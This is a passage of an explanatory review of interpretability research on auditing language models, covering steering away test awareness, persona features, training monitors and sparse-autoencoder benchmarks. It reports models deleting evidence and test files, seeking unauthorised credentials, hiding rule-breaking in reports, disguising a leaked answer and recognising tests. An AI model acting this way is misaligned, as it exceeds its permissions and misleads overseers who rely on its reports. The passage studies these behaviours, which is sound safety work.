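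Bau told Mounk that most questions about how a network works are ultimately about what information it contains and what information it uses. Computational linguists were arguing about this distinction before the newer group of researchers arrived, and both groups now work on it under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

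## What has it contributed to checking real AI systems?

Developers have used interpretability to help explain why a model's test results looked so good and to notice some problems during training. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which began examining its models' internals before release with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. To judge each case, we need to know what the researchers found, whether a simpler method would have found it, whether the finding changed a decision, and who checked the finding.

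### A model with a planted goal

The most direct way to test an auditor is to hide something in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. Olah's team did this with image networks, and in 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues did it with a language model. They gave the model a hidden goal through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Researchers who did not know the goal then tried to identify it. Amodei was referring to this experiment when he said that several teams had found a planted fault, some of them with interpretability tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the things sparse autoencoders are good for.

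The same team admired the experiment but saw a weakness. The investigators' dataset included a small share of obviously suspicious fine-tuning documents, so some of their solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". If a real model picked up a goal by accident, there might be no such documents to find. No release depended on the exercise, but its result is easier to check than a real audit's because the organisers knew the right answer.

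### A perfect score from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80 per cent of the time it said that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful when they say this, so Sonnet 4.5 might still misbehave in ordinary use.

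Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model, then compared how active its features were near the start and at the end of the later stages of training. Several of the features whose activity increased most on tests for misbehaviour related to fake or fictional material, although the researchers had not trained the autoencoder to find signs of testing. One of these features responded to fabricated claims and made the model more likely to produce words such as "fake" and "suspicious".

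The researchers then used steering vectors to suppress this recognition and see how the model behaved without it. Some of the vectors came from the difference in activations between just two sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Others were features from the sparse autoencoder.

The researchers tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of sentences and ten from the sparse autoencoder. All of them made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, the model misbehaved in 0 to 5 per cent of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 or 9 per cent. In one scenario, company emails revealed that a scan would soon expose the model's misconduct and that the model could delete the files first without leaving a record. Normally it refused to delete them. When the researchers subtracted one of the sentence-pair vectors, it did its routine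 work and then deleted the files.

Ten randomly chosen features, applied at the same strength as the others from the autoencoder, had less effect on the mentions of testing and caused no misbehaviour. The result therefore did not come simply from disturbing the model. But it varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest rate with steering |
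|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80 per cent | 0 | 8–9 per cent |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 per cent | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10 per cent | 0 | 0 |

The financial crimes result is reassuring because the model behaved well even though it seldom mentioned a test. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some but not all of the model's improvement over its predecessors.

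Google DeepMind's team wrote that steering had revealed misalignment in Sonnet 4.5 at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. The evidence does not quite support this, because the figure is the highest result from 14 vectors and steering can cause misbehaviour as well as uncover it. For example, a vector meant to represent testing might also contain something about ethics, so subtracting it would make the model less ethical. A comparison with random features would not expose that problem. The team called it an important possibility to check but doubted that it had happened here. Anthropic also noted that the steered model deleted the files without giving reasons, which is unusual when a model misbehaves naturally and might mean that steering had impaired its reasoning.

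Anthropic looked for the same effect in 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot, without steering. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features only weakly predicted which were bad.

Simpler methods were enough to notice the problem, since the model kept mentioning tests. Anthropic also studied the trend without using activations, by exaggerating the difference between the predictions of the new model and an older one:

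exaggerated logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits)

With α = 1, the model mentioned tests more often and, in many cases, sooner. But neither method shows how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. More realistic tests might show this, but Google DeepMind's team thinks they will be very hard to build in the long run, partly because models can detect text written by other models. The team could not think of an alternative it expected to work better than steering.

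Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The audit changed how the company interpreted the model's test scores, and Anthropic used the result to argue for more realistic tests and for making such audits standard. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Outside researchers, including Hua in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, discussed the experiments within days but could not repeat them without access to Claude's activations. They can study the same problem in open models by training them to recognise tests, so that they know what to look for.

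### Why a pair of sentences was enough

Google DeepMind said the best steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from a single pair of prompts. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and said it would have predicted at the time that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

Using a pair of sentences lets the researcher choose the concept. The two sentences share their grammar and nearly all their words, so subtracting one's activations from the other's removes most of what they have in common and leaves the difference between fiction and reality. A sparse autoencoder instead learns whichever features best reconstruct the activations, and there may not be one for "this is a test". The ten features Anthropic used represented closely related ideas, including fantasy, living in a simulation, and lessons or tests from God.

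The comparison was not entirely fair. Anthropic scaled the autoencoder's features to the same length but let the sentence-pair vectors vary in length, so some of the sentence-pair vectors may have pushed the model harder. In a second experiment with longer simulated conversations, the feature for fake or suspicious content was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The evidence shows that the autoencoder's features were no better than the sentence-pair vectors, but not that they were much worse.

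The autoencoder was more useful at the start, when the researchers used it to find features they had not specified. Google DeepMind's team similarly recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering the unexpected, but thinks that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used only contrast vectors to suppress test recognition.

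### Personas behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to investigate emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links this behavior to features that represent certain characters, and reports that one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, was particularly effective at controlling it. Strengthening the feature made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so.

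The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes signalled misalignment before OpenAI's ordinary tests detected it. This is plausible because tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a test of 100 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. An internal signal could appear earlier, but a developer would still need to know how often it gives false alarms.

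OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the damage, even if the data had nothing to do with alignment. A developer can make this repair without knowing about the persona feature.

Other researchers have checked the main finding more thoroughly than most results in this area. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). By steering single features, they made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

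A direction that researchers find in a misaligned model might still be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions from the model before it is fine-tuned to misbehave. It also compares their effects with those of random directions, and tests whether they represent a persona or only a writing style, which earlier studies had found hard to separate.

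Anthropic used similar evidence in its assessment of Sonnet 4.5. A feature representing mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active on the misbehaviour tests as training went on. The company took this as a sign that training had really improved the model's alignment by suppressing its representations of misaligned characters.

### Monitoring a model during training

Probes can also serve as monitors. They use activations that the model computes anyway, so they add little cost, and Google DeepMind's team considers them cheap and effective. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features from a sparse autoencoder in much the same way:

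1. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, with the help of matched pairs of prompts.
2. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each feature.
3. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set.
4. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the system removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as fiction in which a character lies.
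5. People read the most worrying groups.

The sorting is necessary because the third step produces many false alarms. Even if the training transcripts were just like the reference set, each feature would flag one transcript in 100, and twenty independent features would together flag about 18 in 100.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer's files for the criteria for scoring its work, and a "strategic manipulation" feature became active. In another, a bug in the training setup left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, as in emergent misalignment.

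Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor found. This is clearer evidence than the Sonnet 4.5 audit that a finding changed a decision, but the decisions were about training rather than release. A person or another language model could have spotted the search for scoring criteria by reading the transcript. The monitor helped find it among a very large number of transcripts, and comparing the monitor with a language model that reads transcripts would show how much it added.

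Nanda had warned that a model might learn to disguise its feature activations if it were rewarded or penalised for them. The company avoided this danger by doing neither. Fixing the problems that a monitor finds still creates some pressure towards disguise, because the problems it misses remain. But this pressure is much weaker, since the training process never receives the monitor's readings.

### Calm models and reckless actions

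An active feature shows what the model represents, but its name can be a poor guide to how it affects behaviour. Anthropic found this when it studied Mythos Preview using its earlier work on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers derived a vector for each emotion by comparing activations on stories whose characters felt those emotions. The vectors respond to the emotions of any character in a text, and Anthropic does not treat them as evidence that the model feels anything.

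The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before the destructive act and let the model continue, with and without steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Vectors for frustration and paranoia, and for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

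A developer who relied on the labels would probably have mistakenly tried to make the model calmer. But negative emotions don't necessarily make models safe either. When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed a task, its representation of desperation grew, then dropped when the model cheated on the test.

Suppressing one feature and amplifying it both made the model less likely to take a risky action. An early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model did not consider searching for the credentials and worked by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. An auditor therefore has to test what a feature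 does at several strengths before using it to control a model.

The internal methods were less successful at explaining where the reckless behaviour came from. The researchers had trouble linking the changes during training to particular representations. In some cases they found a likely cause by searching the training data for key phrases, which requires no interpretability.

### Translating activations into English

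Sparse autoencoders leave researchers with thousands or millions of features to label. Anthropic's newer method produces a description in ordinary language, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains how it works. One language model, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into text. A second, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the text alone:

activation → description → reconstructed activation

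Training improves both models together by comparing the reconstructed activation with the original. The descriptions are uninformative at first but improve as the reconstructions become more accurate. Researchers have no correct descriptions to supply, and this training does not require any.

A description can contain errors even when the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, and does not count the method as mechanistic. Anthropic trusts a description more if the same idea comes up at several positions in the text.

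When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer to look for cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it. It first removed scenarios that openly referred to testing. Of the model's remaining turns, 83.0 per cent showed no sign of recognition, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed some form of recognition, which the model usually did not mention. In one conversation, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model responded with concern and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's output described a safety test with a scoring rubric.

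For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic and found hidden recognition in only seven, or about 0.3 per cent. This suggests that the verbalizer does not report tests indiscriminately. But coding sessions have little in common with conversations about suicide, and the company acknowledged that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

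The verbalizer also found signs that Mythos Preview was thinking about being graded, which the sparse autoencoder had missed. The model had instructions not to modify any test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken, without mentioning it in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens, although the model never wrote about being graded. The autoencoder had a feature for deliberate rule-breaking that became active, but none for graders, perhaps because it was too small. Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts about grading influenced what the model did. A simple probe for test recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the two methods could not often confirm each other.

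### What later system cards report

Anthropic has continued to suppress new models' recognition that they are being tested. In Mythos Preview, this moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and even with this suppression, the model behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The researchers ran these experiments on an early version of the model, so the numbers may not apply exactly to the final one.

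The results for Opus 4.6 had been similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses an innocent explanation, that the model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, it would also make this check in real conversations, and suppressing the check would make the model look worse than it is. Mowshowitz thought this explanation should not be hard to test.

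In Opus 4.7, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, according to the technology website All Things How. Anthropic said that the result needed more work and that it had not fully resolved the matter before release. The finding added to the company's stated doubts about the model, but Anthropic still released it.

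In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Teaching a model which actions are forbidden will not help much if it already represents them as forbidden.

The space given to internal analyses has varied. They took up about 26 pages of the report on Sonnet 4.5 and 32 pages of the one on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives them about five pages, in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The assessment's summary relies on behavioural tests and on monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Page counts are a crude measure, and a method that has become routine needs less explanation. But placing the analyses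 in the reliability section fits how the Sonnet 4.5 audit used internal evidence, which was mainly to check whether the other tests could be trusted.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments in these reports, so they have mostly checked the reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated test recognition and relied largely on evaluators from the same family of models, which might share the same blind spots. It argues that some of the conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The objection about shared blind spots also applies to some of the internal methods, since Anthropic trained the verbalizer for Mythos Preview from an earlier version of the same model and used Claude to sort the transcripts that its monitor flagged.

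OpenAI and Google appear to publish less about each release than Anthropic does. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complains that Google described many of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, though he says Anthropic sometimes does this too. These are one commentator's impressions of whole reports, so they do not measure how much interpretability each company does. Both companies also publish such work outside these reports, OpenAI in a research paper on personas and Google DeepMind's team in posts about its investigations.

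### When a model's written reasoning is not enough

Google DeepMind's best example of checking a real model needed no interpretability tools. Gemini had appeared to resist shutdown while working on a maths task. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They had planned to use more complicated methods only if simple ones failed.

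Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour. That strengthens the case for internal methods, but demand for them already existed. Anthropic had begun its audits a year earlier because it worried that models might develop subtle forms of misalignment that behavioural tests would miss.

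In one episode from the training and internal use of Mythos Preview, the model accidentally saw the answer to a question it was supposed to work out itself. It submitted the leaked number but deliberately gave a wider margin of error, and wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read its reasoning could have caught this. Internal features associated with avoiding suspicion were also active, but they only confirmed what the model had written.

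In the other episode, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a signal to "potential checkers". A person reading the code could have seen that the line was false, but the internal evidence also suggested why the model had added it.

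## Where has it lost to simpler methods, and how have researchers responded?

Sparse autoencoders have lost to simpler methods in most direct comparisons on practical tasks. The three best-known comparisons appeared in early 2025 and tested whether autoencoders could steer a model towards a topic, classify texts and detect harmful requests. Researchers have since found ways to steer models much better with autoencoders, but telling the model what to write still works better.

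These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against looking inside models. Some of the methods that beat them, such as linear probes and steering vectors, also use a model's activations, and none of the three comparisons tested circuits.

### Steering a model towards a topic

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared 15 methods on two small Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Google DeepMind's published autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that should represent it. For each concept, they collected 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not, to train the other methods.

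In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The researchers combined the three ratings:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero.

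In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. The score, AUC, is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
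| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks from examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder with examples | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
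| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model and counts words in the text | – | 0.914 |

An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that more than 80 per cent of the answers steered with autoencoder features got a zero on at least one rating.

Prompting had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. With every steering method, pushing the activations harder also made the model worse at following the original instruction, a problem that prompting avoids.

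The difference in means beat the autoencoder partly because it was computed from examples of the exact concept. For the autoencoder, Wu and colleagues relied on labels that a language model had written for its features, and they acknowledge that these labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. When they used the examples to help choose features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the gap in detection came from choosing the wrong feature. But counting words scored 0.914, so the test is weak evidence of how well any method would detect a concept with no characteristic vocabulary.

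The benchmark also leaves out the cases where developers have the most reason to steer a model's internal activations instead of prompting it. A prompt can easily make a model write about baseball, but if a model suspects it is being tested, a prompt saying otherwise might not convince it. Anthropic used steering for this problem in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Choosing better features

Features chosen for detection were slightly worse for steering, which suggests that a feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, distinguishes input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. Most features are mainly one or the other. When the researchers kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the autoencoders'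 steering scores nearly tripled. The autoencoders beat every other activation-based method at one layer and reached 90.7 per cent of the best such method's score at another.

Tripling the autoencoder scores still left them below prompting's. On the larger Gemma model, the original scores were 0.14 and 0.19, so tripling them would give about 0.4 and 0.6, while prompting scored about 1.07.

Other researchers confirmed that the choice of feature matters. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a different way of selecting features raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the larger one.

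Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels given to autoencoder features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still fell short of prompting.

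The comparison with LoRA favors the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than a label written by a language model, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, whereas the original benchmark sampled from the whole list of labels.

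They found that dropping the filter for effects on the output made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the near-tripling Arad and colleagues got from such a filter. Good labels may already favour features that affect the output. Choosing several features at once is still difficult. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that adding more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering, because some had little effect or made it worse.

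AxBench therefore made autoencoders look worse at steering than they are, but its finding that prompting works better has held up. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A linear probe uses every activation in a layer, so with few examples it might learn accidental patterns. If an autoencoder has sorted those activations into meaningful features, a probe that uses only the few relevant ones should be less likely to do this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another.

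For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained directly on the model's activations. To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set. They then checked whether letting the researcher also try autoencoder probes improved the results on new data.

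With plenty of data, having autoencoder probes as an option made the average result slightly worse, although they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks. They also gave no overall advantage with as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. The researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, or when the test data was in a different style or language. The autoencoder probe again had no overall advantage, and it often did worse when the style or language changed.

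In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The label was accurate for the English text people had looked at, but a person would expect the feature to work in other languages too.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one task. That team had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word or piece of a word. When they tried the first approach on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes were still looking only at the last token, so the researchers gave them a way to use the whole text as well:

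score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, v is the direction the probe detects, and aₜ is a learned weight that determines how much that token contributes to the probe's output. The autoencoders beat this baseline only 8.7 per cent of the time. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, says that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers still thought that future versions might prove useful.

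The study tested only concepts that already had labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only a little. In one result that favoured autoencoders, a single feature for ungrammatical text revealed that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the probe had learned some of the mistakes it was trained on.

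### Harmful requests in a new disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task closer to AI safety. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a model, even those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards.

The researchers trained probes on one set of prompts and jailbreaks, then tested them on others. They also turned harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, so that a probe that had learned only to recognise alarming words should fail. For example, some training prompts asked how many words a dangerous request contained, while some test prompts asked for the same kind of text in capital letters.

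The researchers expected autoencoder features to work better when the prompts changed, but an ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes using a single autoencoder feature fit even the training data poorly. Probes using about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

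This was partly because the autoencoder had lost information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. The autoencoder may also have had no clean feature for harmful intent, or the concept may be a mixture of many others. Smith and colleagues could not tell which. They also realised that features can represent misleading patterns as well as useful ones, so a probe that uses fewer features may still pick misleading ones.

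This experiment could not have shown much of an advantage for autoencoders, because the linear probe already performed almost as well as possible. The autoencoder had also helped the researchers discover, before the main test, that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they had removed this clue. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks.

Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, so the two are not independent. The Stanford team behind AxBench reached a similar conclusion on different tasks, so it is less likely that one group's methods were to blame. Some results favour autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which removing autoencoder features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, when labelled data was scarce. Google DeepMind's team later noted that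 autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though they lost when all the text was in English.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

After its March results, the Google DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced a broader change, from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress.

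The team gave two kinds of reason. First, models had become more interesting to study, because some now recognised tests or exploited flaws in how developers scored them, and researchers had better ways to plant such behaviour. Second, the team was disappointed with progress on complete explanations. Autoencoders still left large errors, and models could compensate when researchers disabled a component, as the backup heads had done in the Mary-and-John circuit. Many important behaviours now also involved long written reasoning and repeated use of software tools, which existing methods could not explain well.

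The team admitted that it had judged autoencoders poorly for much of 2024, by measuring how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It improved these scores, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a slightly lower error would allow researchers to do. By its own account, the team learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. It learned far more from tests such as the one on harmful requests.

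In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later showed that reconstruction can be misleading. They created artificial data from known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. According to the conference version, three of the four designs explained around 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

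Google DeepMind now wants each project to have a long-term goal that matters for safety and a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal on today's models. For example, if the goal is to detect deception in future AI systems, the proxy task might be to detect when a current model lies about having faked a test. The team recommends trying simple methods first and developing new ones only if those fail.

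In one project the team supervised, every training example contained a misleading clue, and the researchers had to stop a model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing activations related to the unwanted concept during training. The same method could prevent emergent misalignment.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach, but the team advises them to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they want to continue without one, the team advises setting another deadline and extending the project only once.

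A proxy task can also mislead researchers. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. It would do well on a test full of such cases but fail on a model that hid its intentions. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether the task still represents the problem they care about.

One commenter objected that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The team had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much open-ended research to do, but they expected curiosity alone to attract more than enough people to it. Their reply shows that they did not want to end basic research, but not whether two weeks is long enough to recognise a good idea. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, would have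 been hard to justify by a two-week rule.

The team answered "Maybe?" when asked whether it was giving up. It had abandoned complete reverse engineering as its own goal, but did not think everyone else should do the same.

### What autoencoders are still good for

One project helps explain why the Google DeepMind team still values autoencoders for discovery. Researchers studying false statements came across features that seemed to track whether the model had information about a person or thing. When they strengthened or suppressed these features, the model made up facts about unfamiliar things or replied that it did not know the answers to simple questions. The researchers had not been looking for features that affect whether a model answers, so this effect was good evidence that the features did track whether the model had the information.

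In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally that autoencoders may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the three comparisons, because they all began with a concept the researchers had already chosen.

It is unclear how much better autoencoders are than probes at discovering concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to notice that AI-written texts in a dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. They then found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing what activated it. But they needed labelled examples to train the probe, whereas an autoencoder can suggest a concept before anyone has collected examples of it. A fair test would measure how often those suggestions are new and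 useful.

### Casper's call for engineering tests

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, had asked for practical tests almost three years before Google DeepMind's announcement. In a series of forum posts in 2023, he argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools as engineers would, by whether they help people do something useful with a network. He thought too much of the field relied on toy problems, selected examples and explanations that merely seemed right to the researchers. He suggested planting faults in networks to see which tools helped people find them.

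Olah's team had resisted benchmarks in 2020, but Casper worried that without practical tests, the field might not notice if its descriptions were wrong or useless. The history of autoencoders supports his concern, since researchers spent a year or more improving reconstruction before they learned how poorly the features did on other tasks.

The field has largely accepted his argument about how to test its tools. The audit of a model with a hidden goal was the kind of test he wanted, and the Google DeepMind team names him among those who made its points earlier. His demand for tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives is harder to meet. Linear probes may meet it for monitoring, but there are still few practical problems on which an autoencoder or a circuit has clearly beaten a strong baseline.

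### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more fundamental criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour depends on weak connections between a huge number of parts. Meteorologists do not track every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by measuring what each neuron contributed.

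Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture everything it does, developers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same. They think a short explanation will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

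They also list methods that excited researchers at first but later ran into problems, including feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. In one case from 2021, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset and found a different pattern. In another, from 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

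This list is useful but not entirely fair to the field. Olah adopted the word "mechanistic" partly to separate his work from saliency maps, so the failure of saliency maps was one of the reasons for studying circuits. The argument about length also depends on the premise that a person must be able to hold the whole explanation in mind. Olah had accepted that a full explanation might be as long as the Linux kernel, which no programmer remembers in full but programmers can still read and check in sections.

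The argument about rare cases is stronger. In its December post, Google DeepMind's team described networks as having some readable structure and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It thought interpretability had succeeded mainly on the readable part. A company can use this partial knowledge to investigate a particular failure, but not to rule out a rare one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is not a neutral judge. One method from the original work on representation engineering looks for the main direction in which pairs of activations differ. In AxBench, it scored 0.127 for steering, below the autoencoder's 0.165. Difference in means, a simpler method that also works on whole patterns of activity, did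 better than both. The evidence therefore supports some top-down methods over autoencoders, but not representation engineering as a whole over all of mechanistic interpretability.

### Nanda on deceptive models

In May 2025 Nanda argued in a forum post that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI, a change of emphasis from his more hopeful view in 2022.

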